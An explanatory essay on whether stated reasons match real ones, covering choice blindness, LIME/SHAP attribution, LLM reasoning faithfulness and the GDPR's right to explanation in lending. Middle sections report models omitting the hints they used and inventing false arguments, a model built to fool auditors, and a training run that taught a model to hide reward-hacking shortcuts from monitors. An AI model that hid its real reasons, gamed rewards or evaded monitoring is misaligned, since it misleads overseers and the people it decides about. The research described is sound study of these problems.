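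The ruling is narrow. Officials may have unstated political motives, and judges will not normally inquire into their thinking without strong evidence of bad faith. But the Court would not accept a *pretext*, a stated reason that hides the real one. It explained that agencies have to give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and examining an invented reason would achieve nothing. Justice Thomas, dissenting, said that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy would now allege bad motives and demand the agency's files. The risk is real, though few agencies leave as much evidence of pretext as this one did.

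### How well people know their own reasons

An official who is trying to be honest can still give the wrong reason for a decision. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

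Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter secretly switched the pictures, then showed participants the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. By Wu's account, participants caught only 13 per cent of the switches as they happened. The rest of the time they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. The British Psychological Society reports that these reasons were no different from genuine ones in emotion, detail or confidence. Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switches but were afraid to say so.

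The researchers called this *choice blindness*, and it occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen one, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the researchers replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half the time.

Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers, then sometimes showed them the other answer and told them they had selected it. The participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 switches. One participant had chosen between two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

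These experiments show that people can give fluent, confident reasons that did not produce their choice, but not that people's reasons are usually false when nobody has switched anything. Some of Wu's participants missed the switch but still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Choosing a face also takes little thought. A loan officer, who has a file and a written policy to consult, might do better, but probably not perfectly. Even on moral and political questions, where many people have firm opinions, participants caught only a third to a half of the answers that researchers had reversed.

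*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that a language model's later explanation can likewise rationalise a choice without showing that the stated reason caused it. A mistaken reason can also change what a person does next. In follow-up studies that Wu cites, people went on to prefer the faces they had mistakenly defended.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics expect too much of machines, citing evidence that people misunderstand their own decisions. A judge who explains a sentence says which factors mattered and roughly how much. Nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain, and a prejudice she is unaware of will not appear in her reasons. She may even have chosen the outcome before looking for a precedent. Zerilli and colleagues conclude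 that a society that accepts such explanations from judges should not ban a model just because nobody can trace its inner workings. In their view, a list of the main factors and their weights should usually be enough, and the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever or whatever makes the decision.

This is a good argument against demanding a full account of a model's workings, but it does not allow the lender to put just any respectable reason in its letter. In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of reasons is often enough if it can track the system's behaviour. A letter that cites a missed payment when the postcode determined the decision would fail that test.

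The American cases give some support to the charge of a double standard. Judges usually accept an official's stated grounds without asking what really moved him, which is about as lenient as Zerilli, Knott and colleagues describe. But when there is strong evidence of bad faith, officials have to provide more than their own account. In the census case, the parties agreed to add over 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record, and officials testified under oath. Because of choice blindness, an honest official may only repeat the same mistaken reason when questioned, but documents and earlier decisions can contradict it.

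Judges also have a reason for leniency that does not apply to software. The Supreme Court avoids inquiring into officials' motives partly because doing so intrudes on another branch of government. An auditor can rerun the lender's model with a different postcode, perhaps in seconds, without harming anyone's privacy or independence. It can be fair to ask more of a machine if it is much easier to check than a Secretary of Commerce, whose decision no court can rerun with one fact changed.

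Critics also point out that an algorithm, unlike a person, cannot be dismissed or disgraced for deciding badly. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues reply that penalties exist to counteract motives that lead people to decide badly, and that a machine has no such motives. That may be true of the scoring model, but the lender that owns it may profit from a factor it would rather not disclose.

Scale is a further problem. A loan officer with a grudge against one district affects only the applicants she sees, and a colleague might treat them better. A model with the same bias applies it to every applicant from that district. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues answer that a supreme court's ruling also affects a whole country, and that higher stakes call for more transparency from people and machines alike. This reply is consistent, but it concedes most of the critics' point, because it implies that a lender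 should examine a model that decides ten thousand applications more closely than an officer who decides fifty.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the comparison for a different reason. He argues that even if people and machines are equally opaque, human opacity is familiar and similar from person to person, while AI systems vary widely and change quickly. They might discriminate, and hide it, in new ways. An auditor knows to look for favours to an officer's brother but might not think to check what phone an applicant used. Hill does not offer much evidence that hidden human reasoning is as safe as he suggests, but his argument is still a sensible reason to test an unfamiliar system more thoroughly, at least until people know how it tends to go wrong.

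### The postcode that the letter left out

Suppose the lender's model adds up points, and the applicant scored 50, over the limit of 30, partly because of her postcode. Her letter lists only her income and her missed payment. Whether omitting the postcode matters depends on how the 50 points break down.

| | Low income | Missed payment | Postcode | Score without the postcode | Score without the missed payment |
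|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 25 | 23 | 2 | 48 (refused) | 27 (accepted) |
| Case B | 20 | 15 | 15 | 35 (refused) | 35 (refused) |
| Case C | 10 | 15 | 25 | 25 (accepted) | 35 (refused) |

In case A, the omission does her no harm. The lender would have refused her without the postcode, and if she gets the missed payment removed from her record, she will get the loan. But if her neighbour scores 29 before the postcode adds its 2 points, the lender will refuse him because of those points.

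In case B, the two stated factors are enough to justify the refusal under the lender's own rule, but the letter is a poor guide to what she should do next. She might spend a month getting her bank to admit its mistake, apply again and be surprised by another refusal.

In case C, the letter omits the factor that made the lender refuse her loan. A missed payment is a good reason for caution, and a stricter lender might refuse everyone who has one, but this lender would have accepted someone with the same income and the same missed payment who lived elsewhere. By its own scoring, the reasons in the letter add up to only 25 points, not enough for a refusal. *Chenery* applies to government agencies and not to private lenders, but its logic fits because the lender is defending the refusal with a judgement it never made.

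If the postcode stands in for race, the letter also conceals discrimination. Discovering this would take a comparison with applicants from other areas, which the letter gives her no reason to request. Checking whether missed payments predict default wouldn't reveal it, because they may well do so. A more innocent explanation could be that the lender has her old address on file, which she could quickly correct if she knew it mattered. Or the lender might believe that postcodes predict default fairly, in which case it should say so and let her dispute it.

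Whether a stated reason must be the one that produced the decision therefore depends on how it will be used. Someone checking a proof, asking whether a fixed rule required a decision, or judging whether a policy is defensible in general can ignore where the argument came from. But anyone who wants to know whether a decision-maker used its discretion honestly or discriminated needs the reason it acted on. A loan applicant also needs that reason to correct an error that led the lender to reject her, so it matters that the EU's highest court has asked for the procedure "actually applied". If she only wants to know what to change before applying again, an approximate account is enough, provided it reliably predicts the lender's decision.

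## How faithful machine explanations are

People can read the reason that actually produced a decision from a model's formula if the formula is simple enough. Otherwise, they can look for the reason by testing the model from outside or, if it works in language, by asking it. Researchers have examined how far each kind of explanation can be trusted.

### Dividing up a score

*Feature attribution* methods assign each factor a share of the model's output. The best-known shares are Shapley values, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide what people have earned together. For a loan application, the method divides the score among the factors on the form.

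Suppose an applicant with neither a low income nor a recent missed payment scores 10. An applicant with just one of them also scores 10. An applicant with both scores 50, which is over the limit of 30. The two factors together add 40 points, although neither adds anything alone.

Shapley's method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. If the low income comes first, the score stays at 10, and the missed payment then raises it by 40. If the missed payment comes first, it adds nothing and the low income adds 40. Each factor therefore gets 20. For any number of factors, the formula is:

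φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and v(S) is the score when only the factors in the set S are present. The sum covers every set S that does not contain factor i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i, and the second is what i adds to the score when it joins them. For the missed payment, S is either empty or contains only the low income, and each case has a weight of ½. The result is ½ × (10 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 10) = 20.

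But if the applicant gets the missed payment removed from her record, her score falls by 40 points, from 50 to 10. The same happens if her income rises and the missed payment stays. Each factor's Shapley value is 20 points, but removing either one lowers her score by 40. Both figures are correct. The Shapley value averages over situations she isn't in, such as having a missed payment and a good income, while the 40-point drop is measured only from the situation she is in.

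The shares also fail to distinguish this lender from others whose models work quite differently:

| How the model treats the two factors | Score with neither | Score with one | Score with both | Share of each factor | Her score without the missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the combination counts | 10 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 10 (accepted) |
| Each adds 20 points | 10 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 30 (accepted) |
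| Either one is enough | 10 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 (refused) |

All three lenders could send her the same letter, giving 20 points to her income and 20 to the missed payment, but at the third lender, correcting her record would not get her the loan.

None of these figures bears on whether the refusal was right. If her bank caused the missed payment, its share is still 20.

### Fooling the methods and choosing between them

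The formula needs the score the model would give without a factor, but most models can't score a form with a factor such as income left out. Software fills in a substitute value, usually taken from other applicants, and the choice of substitute affects the result. An income that is low compared with the average applicant's may be ordinary for someone her age. The number of combinations also doubles with each added factor, so 20 factors give more than a million.

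Two popular programs take shortcuts. LIME, from 2016, makes many altered copies of an application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP, from 2017, estimates Shapley values. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes both as simple models fitted to predict a complicated model's behaviour near a particular case.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest owner could exploit the altered copies. Many of them look unlike any real application, so a model can treat real people one way and the copies another, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran differently during emissions tests. In their experiments, a model that discriminated by race appeared to rely on harmless factors. An auditor should therefore send the lender realistic pairs of applications rather than rely on an attribution report, because these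 are harder for the model to distinguish from real ones.

Honest users face a different problem, which is how to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues compared popular explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that they often disagreed about which factors mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose. As the figures of 20 and 40 show, two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they answer different questions. But a lender who has both explanations can send the applicant whichever one makes the lender look better.

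### The smallest change that alters the decision

Counterfactual explanations avoid the averaging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) defines a counterfactual as the input closest to the original that changes the model's answer. Anyone who can run the model can check such an explanation. If the lender says that the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment, an auditor can delete the missed payment and look at the new score.

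A counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out factors that mattered. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because the applicant has both a missed payment and a low income, and neither alone would have led to refusal. The lender can correctly say that the applicant would have been approved without the missed payment, or with a higher income, and it chooses which to mention. If the applicant's postcode also contributed to the refusal, the lender could leave that out in the same way.

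What counts as "closest" also depends on a judgement about whether earning 3,000 pounds more a year is a bigger change than having one fewer missed payment. The model can't be used to settle that. For the applicant, the answer may depend on whether her bank replies to letters about the missed payment.

### Cues that models do not mention

With a language model, researchers can ask for an explanation or read the *reasoning trace*, the text the model writes before its final answer. They can't look up the true cause of an answer to compare with either, so they plant one. *CRoS* (2026) describes a version of the usual test:

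1. Researchers ask the model questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. They ask the questions again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers it.
3. They select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. It was right before, so the hint probably made the difference.
4. They count how many of the model's explanations acknowledge the hint's influence.

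If the hint changes 200 answers and 50 of their explanations mention it, the model scores 25 per cent. The questions in *CRoS* are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this kind of test well known. In one experiment, models saw several worked examples in which the correct option was always "A", then answered a new question. They chose "A" more often and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

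Those models wrote out their reasoning only because someone asked them to. Companies later trained models to reason at length before answering, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both figures are averages. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate for such models below 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often made up false arguments for those answers instead of saying that they had used the hints.

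An explanation that leaves out a cue may still give reasons that affected the model's answer. Suppose a clerk has written "I'd refuse this one" at the top of an applicant's file, and a language model lists her low income and missed payment and recommends refusal. The note may have led the model to look for reasons against her, but those reasons may then have produced the recommendation. In that case, the explanation is incomplete, but the reasons it gives contributed to the result. Exame reports that Zaman and Srivastava made this point at a conference in July 2026. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

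The test therefore probably overestimates how often models make up their reasons. It still detects what the applicant most needs to know, because she would certainly want to hear about the clerk's note.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects instead that the test stops working as models get better. Strong models seldom abandon a correct answer because of a planted hint, so researchers have few cases to count. Anthropic admitted in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

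### The sum that the model did another way

Researchers can occasionally compare a model's explanation with what happened inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and together the two sets produced 95.

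When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of the school method, but had learned to add in a different way. Nothing suggests that the explanation was meant to deceive. The experiments with switched photographs showed that people also give reasons that did not motivate them.

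Anyone can check the answer regardless of what produced it, as with the proof that came to a mathematician in a dream, but most loan refusals can't be checked this way. Henselmans and colleagues note that methods of this kind can identify causal links inside smaller models but cannot yet confirm that a moral verdict is based on the considerations that matter.

The sum was also easy enough for the model to do without writing anything down. On harder tasks, a model may need its written steps to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. One way to tell the two apart is to cut the reasoning short and see whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*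 uses another test, which is to insert an error and see whether it carries through to what follows. It argues that the difficulty of the task affects how much the answer depends on the written reasoning.

A loan application with two bad entries is simple to judge, so a model could easily settle on refusal by the first line of its explanation, and the rest of what it writes would have no effect on the decision.

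### Explanations that help people predict

Planting a hint tests whether a model reports one particular influence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes a broader approach, based on the idea that an explanation of how a model really decides should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

The researchers gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted that model's answer for another record that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. If, for example, the predictors get 70 out of 100 right without the explanations and 79 with them, the explanations have corrected 9 of their 30 mistakes, or 30 per cent.

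Every model's explanations improved predictions of its behaviour, correcting between 11 and 37 per cent of mistakes over 7,000 pairs of records. Reasoning traces and explanations written for users gave similar results. A separate study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found that people also predicted better with the explanations, although the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the cases. The explanations also made people more confident, which is good only when the explanations are right.

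So a self-explanation contains real information, but even the best models' explanations left about two thirds of the mistakes uncorrected. All five predictors were wrong after reading 15.1 per cent of the weakest model's explanations, and between 5.8 and 8.8 per cent of those from the leading commercial models. At a rate of 7 per cent, a lender that refused ten thousand people would send about 700 of them a seriously misleading letter.

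In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should keep going and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to keep going and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. A reader could not have detected this inconsistency from the first answer alone.

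The overall figures mostly don't support the suspicion, raised by such cases, that models conceal their prejudices. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant factors. This is somewhat reassuring for an applicant who fears that her letter hides discrimination, though a lender could hardly rely on it without testing its own model.

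### Size, prompting and plausibility

Kalyvas and colleagues had models produce counterfactuals about themselves. A model judged whether a film review was favourable, then tried to reverse its own judgement by changing as few words as possible. The researchers gave it the edited review to check whether its judgement changed. They tested ten older open models with between one billion and about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

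Size may matter less once models are large. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations improved steadily with size within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

More worryingly, when Kalyvas and colleagues prompted a model to identify the key evidence before making its edit, its edits more closely matched the passages that human readers had marked as important, but changed the model's own judgement less often. The instruction had made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. A lender that improves its chatbot by asking customers which explanations they like could easily have the same effect on its explanations.

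### Whether models know themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether models explain their own answers better than other models can. It compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answers. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers infer that a model has some access to its own workings that outsiders lack.

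Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such access. They trained each of two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter its own behaviour and the other model's, using the same kind of data for both. Each model learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself. The two results are compatible, since one concerns explanations that large models write without special training, and the other concerns yes-or-no predictions by small models after training. But there is not yet good reason to assume that a model knows why it did something just because it did it.

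Karvonen and colleagues also developed a better source of evidence. In their system, an AI investigator looks for odd behaviour in answers to tens of thousands of real prompts, then edits the prompt and runs the model again to find the cause. In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program, for instance, Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a function called randomNum could return. When the investigator renamed two of the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled it. Another model invented a file name because its instructions said to reply with no other text. Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing.

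An investigation like this costs one or two dollars. That seems a small price for finding out why a chatbot advised against a loan, provided someone outside the company can run the model.

The researchers then tested whether three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words or lists of concepts could do the same job. Another AI had to predict, with or without a tool, whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's output included the causal link between them for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect.

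The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find odd habits deliberately trained into a model. Those habits stand out because they are unrelated to the conversation, whereas an ordinary mistake comes from something already in the prompt. In the experiment, the AI was also not allowed to change the model's internal activity to see what happened. Doing so might have revealed more.

### Training that teaches models to keep quiet

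A model's explanations also depend on what its developer rewards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October 2026 with Dragan and Popa's shorter *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), includes a natural experiment. In a small training run separate from those that produced Google's products, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning.

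Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that the model learned to mention its shortcuts less often. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. Words connected with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

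In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says that it avoids training models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning, and urges other companies to do the same.

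The lesson applies to lenders too. Suppose a manager marks down every draft letter in which the chatbot mentions a postcode. If the chatbot learns from those marks, it will stop mentioning them. Postcodes may still affect the decisions, and the lender will have removed the easiest evidence that they do.

Some training instead rewards honest reports. *CRoS* reports that a reward using scrambled reasoning makes models more accurate and more faithful. However, results from the hint test may not carry over to other situations. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved a model's score by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on ordinary questions. When they trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about what would change the models' behaviour, the improvement extended to new kinds of prompt. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well, because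 the explanations made specific, confident-sounding predictions that were often wrong.

### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

All this assumes that someone can read the reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues found that, for many commercial models, only the developer can read it, while outsiders get encrypted text or a summary. Companies have a commercial motive to withhold the full text, since a competitor could use it to train its own model.

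Summarizing a model's reasoning is another step at which an explanation can go wrong. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary, and that in 9 of 18 cases the hidden text stated the answer before deriving it. Someone who reads only a tidy summary may mistakenly think the answer came from the derivation.

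A lender that buys such a model may therefore be unable to say what its chatbot wrote before making a recommendation. If the applicant sued the lender, the supplier might hold the only copy of that text.

A checker that sees a model's full reasoning can miss more violations than one that sees only its actions. The UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check another, GPT-6 Astra, for violations in a security simulation. According to Exame, the checker missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the complete reasoning. A plausible account in the reasoning may have led it to dismiss violations it would otherwise have flagged, but OpenAI's documentation includes neither an explanation of the result nor the number of records. The institute suggests that models from the same family may share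 blind spots. It could not easily test this because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models.

Other experiments have found that reading a model's reasoning helps monitors catch problems that its actions alone do not reveal. An investigator would do best to form a view of what happened from the record of actions first, then read the model's account.

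### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a black box has to be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, one applicant in ten may get an account that does not fit her case.

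Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points table, so that the calculation itself is the explanation. She argues that, contrary to common belief, such models need not be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful entries in a table. One of her example models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It uses only age, sex and number of previous offences, and does about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial system that American courts have used.

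Rudin also draws evidence from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several partners held a competition in which entrants had to build a black-box model from loan data and then explain it. Her team instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the black boxes.

Readable models take skill and computing time to build, and Rudin points out that companies can't easily sell a formula that fits on a card. For a lender with a short application form, these are weak reasons not to build one. But a readable rule can still be unacceptable. Rudin's list predicts a new arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record, and many people would object to jailing someone on that basis.

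Rudin's approach is harder to apply to text. A points table cannot process a letter from an applicant explaining what went wrong at her bank, or a doctor's notes on a patient.

### Decisions derived from written rules

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. VERDICT uses a language model to read the documents but not to make the decision. In an invented example, a trial admits only patients with stage IV cancer and adequate kidney function, and a patient has stage III cancer and no kidney test on record.

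1. The language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical statements. It marks each fact as observed, filled in by a policy, or unknown.
2. A *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, derives the decision. Stage III conflicts with the requirement of stage IV, so the patient is ineligible.
3. The solver lists what it had to assume. Here it assumed that the kidneys work well enough, because neither the record nor a policy settled the matter.
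4. It finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which is progression to stage IV.
5. The language model puts all this into ordinary language for the doctor.

The paper also offers a simple test that works for any system, which is to change the condition given as decisive in the explanation, run the case again, and see whether the decision flips. VERDICT always passes if its logical statements are taken as given, because the solver derives both the decision and the decisive condition from them. A language model that decides directly can fail, because the condition it gives as decisive may make no difference to its decision.

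The researchers compared VERDICT with other systems on 552 patient-trial pairs from one collection and 363 from another. VERDICT made the most accurate decisions of the systems tested and applied its policies with perfect consistency, and clinicians preferred its explanations. But for the larger collection, the answers treated as correct came from a panel of five GPT-5 judges, and a clinician checked only a sample.

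The guarantee covers the solver's derivation but not the language model's translation of the text into the solver's input. If the model translates "no evidence of stage IV disease" as stage IV, the solver will produce a valid derivation from a false premise. A doctor can at least see the mistaken entry, trace it to the original sentence and correct it, which she could not do with a fluent prose explanation.

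The method also needs somebody to write the rules down first. This takes little work for a trial, which already has published criteria. A lender would have to decide in advance how many years of punctual repayment outweigh one missed payment, and whether a payment missed because of a bank's error counts. The lender might not want to do this work, but the applicant could then find out what it had decided.

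A solver can check whether a public agency's explanations agree with the legislation that governs it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a checker for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. A language model turns the regulations into logical constraints, and a solver compares them with the facts of a case and the reasons in the agency's letter. If these are inconsistent, the system identifies the provision that the letter conflicts with.

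Suppose the reason given in a woman's refusal letter is that she is a student, but her file shows that she works 25 hours a week. The rules exempt students who work at least 20 hours, so the stated reason cannot justify the refusal. She might still be ineligible because of her income, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla note that a failed check shows only that the explanation is inadequate.

The researchers tried the system on 50 cases from the state's published appeal decisions and found letters that looked reasonable but broke the rules. Everyone in the sample had already appealed, so the cases cannot show how common such letters are. The researchers also had to reconstruct the letters and the facts from the appeal decisions, because they did not have the original files.

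The checker has no access to how the agency reached its decision, so it would pass a letter in which the agency gives a good reason but hides the real one. VERDICT avoids this problem only because its solver both makes and explains the decision. For the same assurance, an agency would have to derive its decision from the written rules and record every fact it applied them to.

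## What the law requires to be explained

A lender that can explain a refusal may prefer not to, but European and American law both limit that choice. In the European Union, the applicant can ask how a computer used her data to reach the decision. In the United States, the lender has to tell her its main reasons for refusing.

### The articles of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a *solely automated decision*, one made without meaningful human involvement, if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents.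 A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 require the lender to tell her, without being asked, that it makes automated decisions, and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the data come from her, and Article 14 when they come from somewhere else. Article 15 lets her ask for the same information later, together with her data.

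None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble. Judges use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create rights by themselves.

### The dispute that began in 2017

Before the GDPR took effect, many commentators said it would entitle people to an explanation of any decision an algorithm made about them. In 2017, sceptics replied that it contained no such right. They argued that the legislators had mentioned an explanation in the preamble but left it out of Article 22, presumably on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains someone's data, usually before it has decided anything, so the "logic involved" can only mean how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so it should mean the same thing. On this reading, the lender could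 tell the applicant that it scores income and payment history without telling her what led it to reject her application.

Other lawyers thought the GDPR did contain a right to explanation if its articles were read together. Mostowy (2022), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, derives it from the right to contest in Article 22. Brkan and Bonnet, in *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation*, describe a "heated doctrinal debate" and base the right on several provisions combined. The argument from the right to contest seems stronger than one that only compares provisions, because a person who doesn't know why she was refused can say little against the decision.

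The dispute was largely academic until 2021, when a court in Amsterdam ordered the taxi platform Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision about its drivers. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), a blog by legal scholars, this was the first such order under the GDPR, and many scholars had expected the provisions to have no practical effect. Uber drivers got no such order in a parallel case because the court found that their deactivations were not fully automated.

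### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit agency. An applicant could then ask both for an explanation and get none, because the agency can say that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision, while the lender can say that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to a Dutch government letter to parliament, the court ruled that producing an automatically generated score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the decision on an application depends mainly on that score, even if a human takes the final decision.

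A clerk who signs every refusal for a score above 30 therefore does not change the applicant's rights. Those rights are less secure if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, because his decision falls outside Article 22 and the duty to explain the logic is certain to apply only to decisions within it. Baum and colleagues wanted a human decision-maker who also has an explanation, but under the GDPR a lender that adds the human may no longer owe the applicant the explanation.

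### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In a case from Vienna, the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

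The agency had given CK only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the score had been produced. The ruling became final, but the agency gave her no more information. When the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had met its obligation, CK sued again.

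The second court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. He listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

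There was good reason to check the agency's explanation, because the score it had shown CK indicated very good credit, yet the phone company had refused her as a bad risk. Either the agency had used a different profile for the phone company or its explanation was wrong. The Viennese judges asked the CJEU what the GDPR required, and it answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

### The procedure "actually applied"

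The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in their own case. Its reasoning largely follows the argument that people need an explanation to contest a decision. In the court's view, the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. For solely automated decisions, the ruling settles the 2017 dispute in favour of a right to an explanation.

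Even if its system is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. The expert's list, with its formula and ranges, would therefore not have been enough by itself. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

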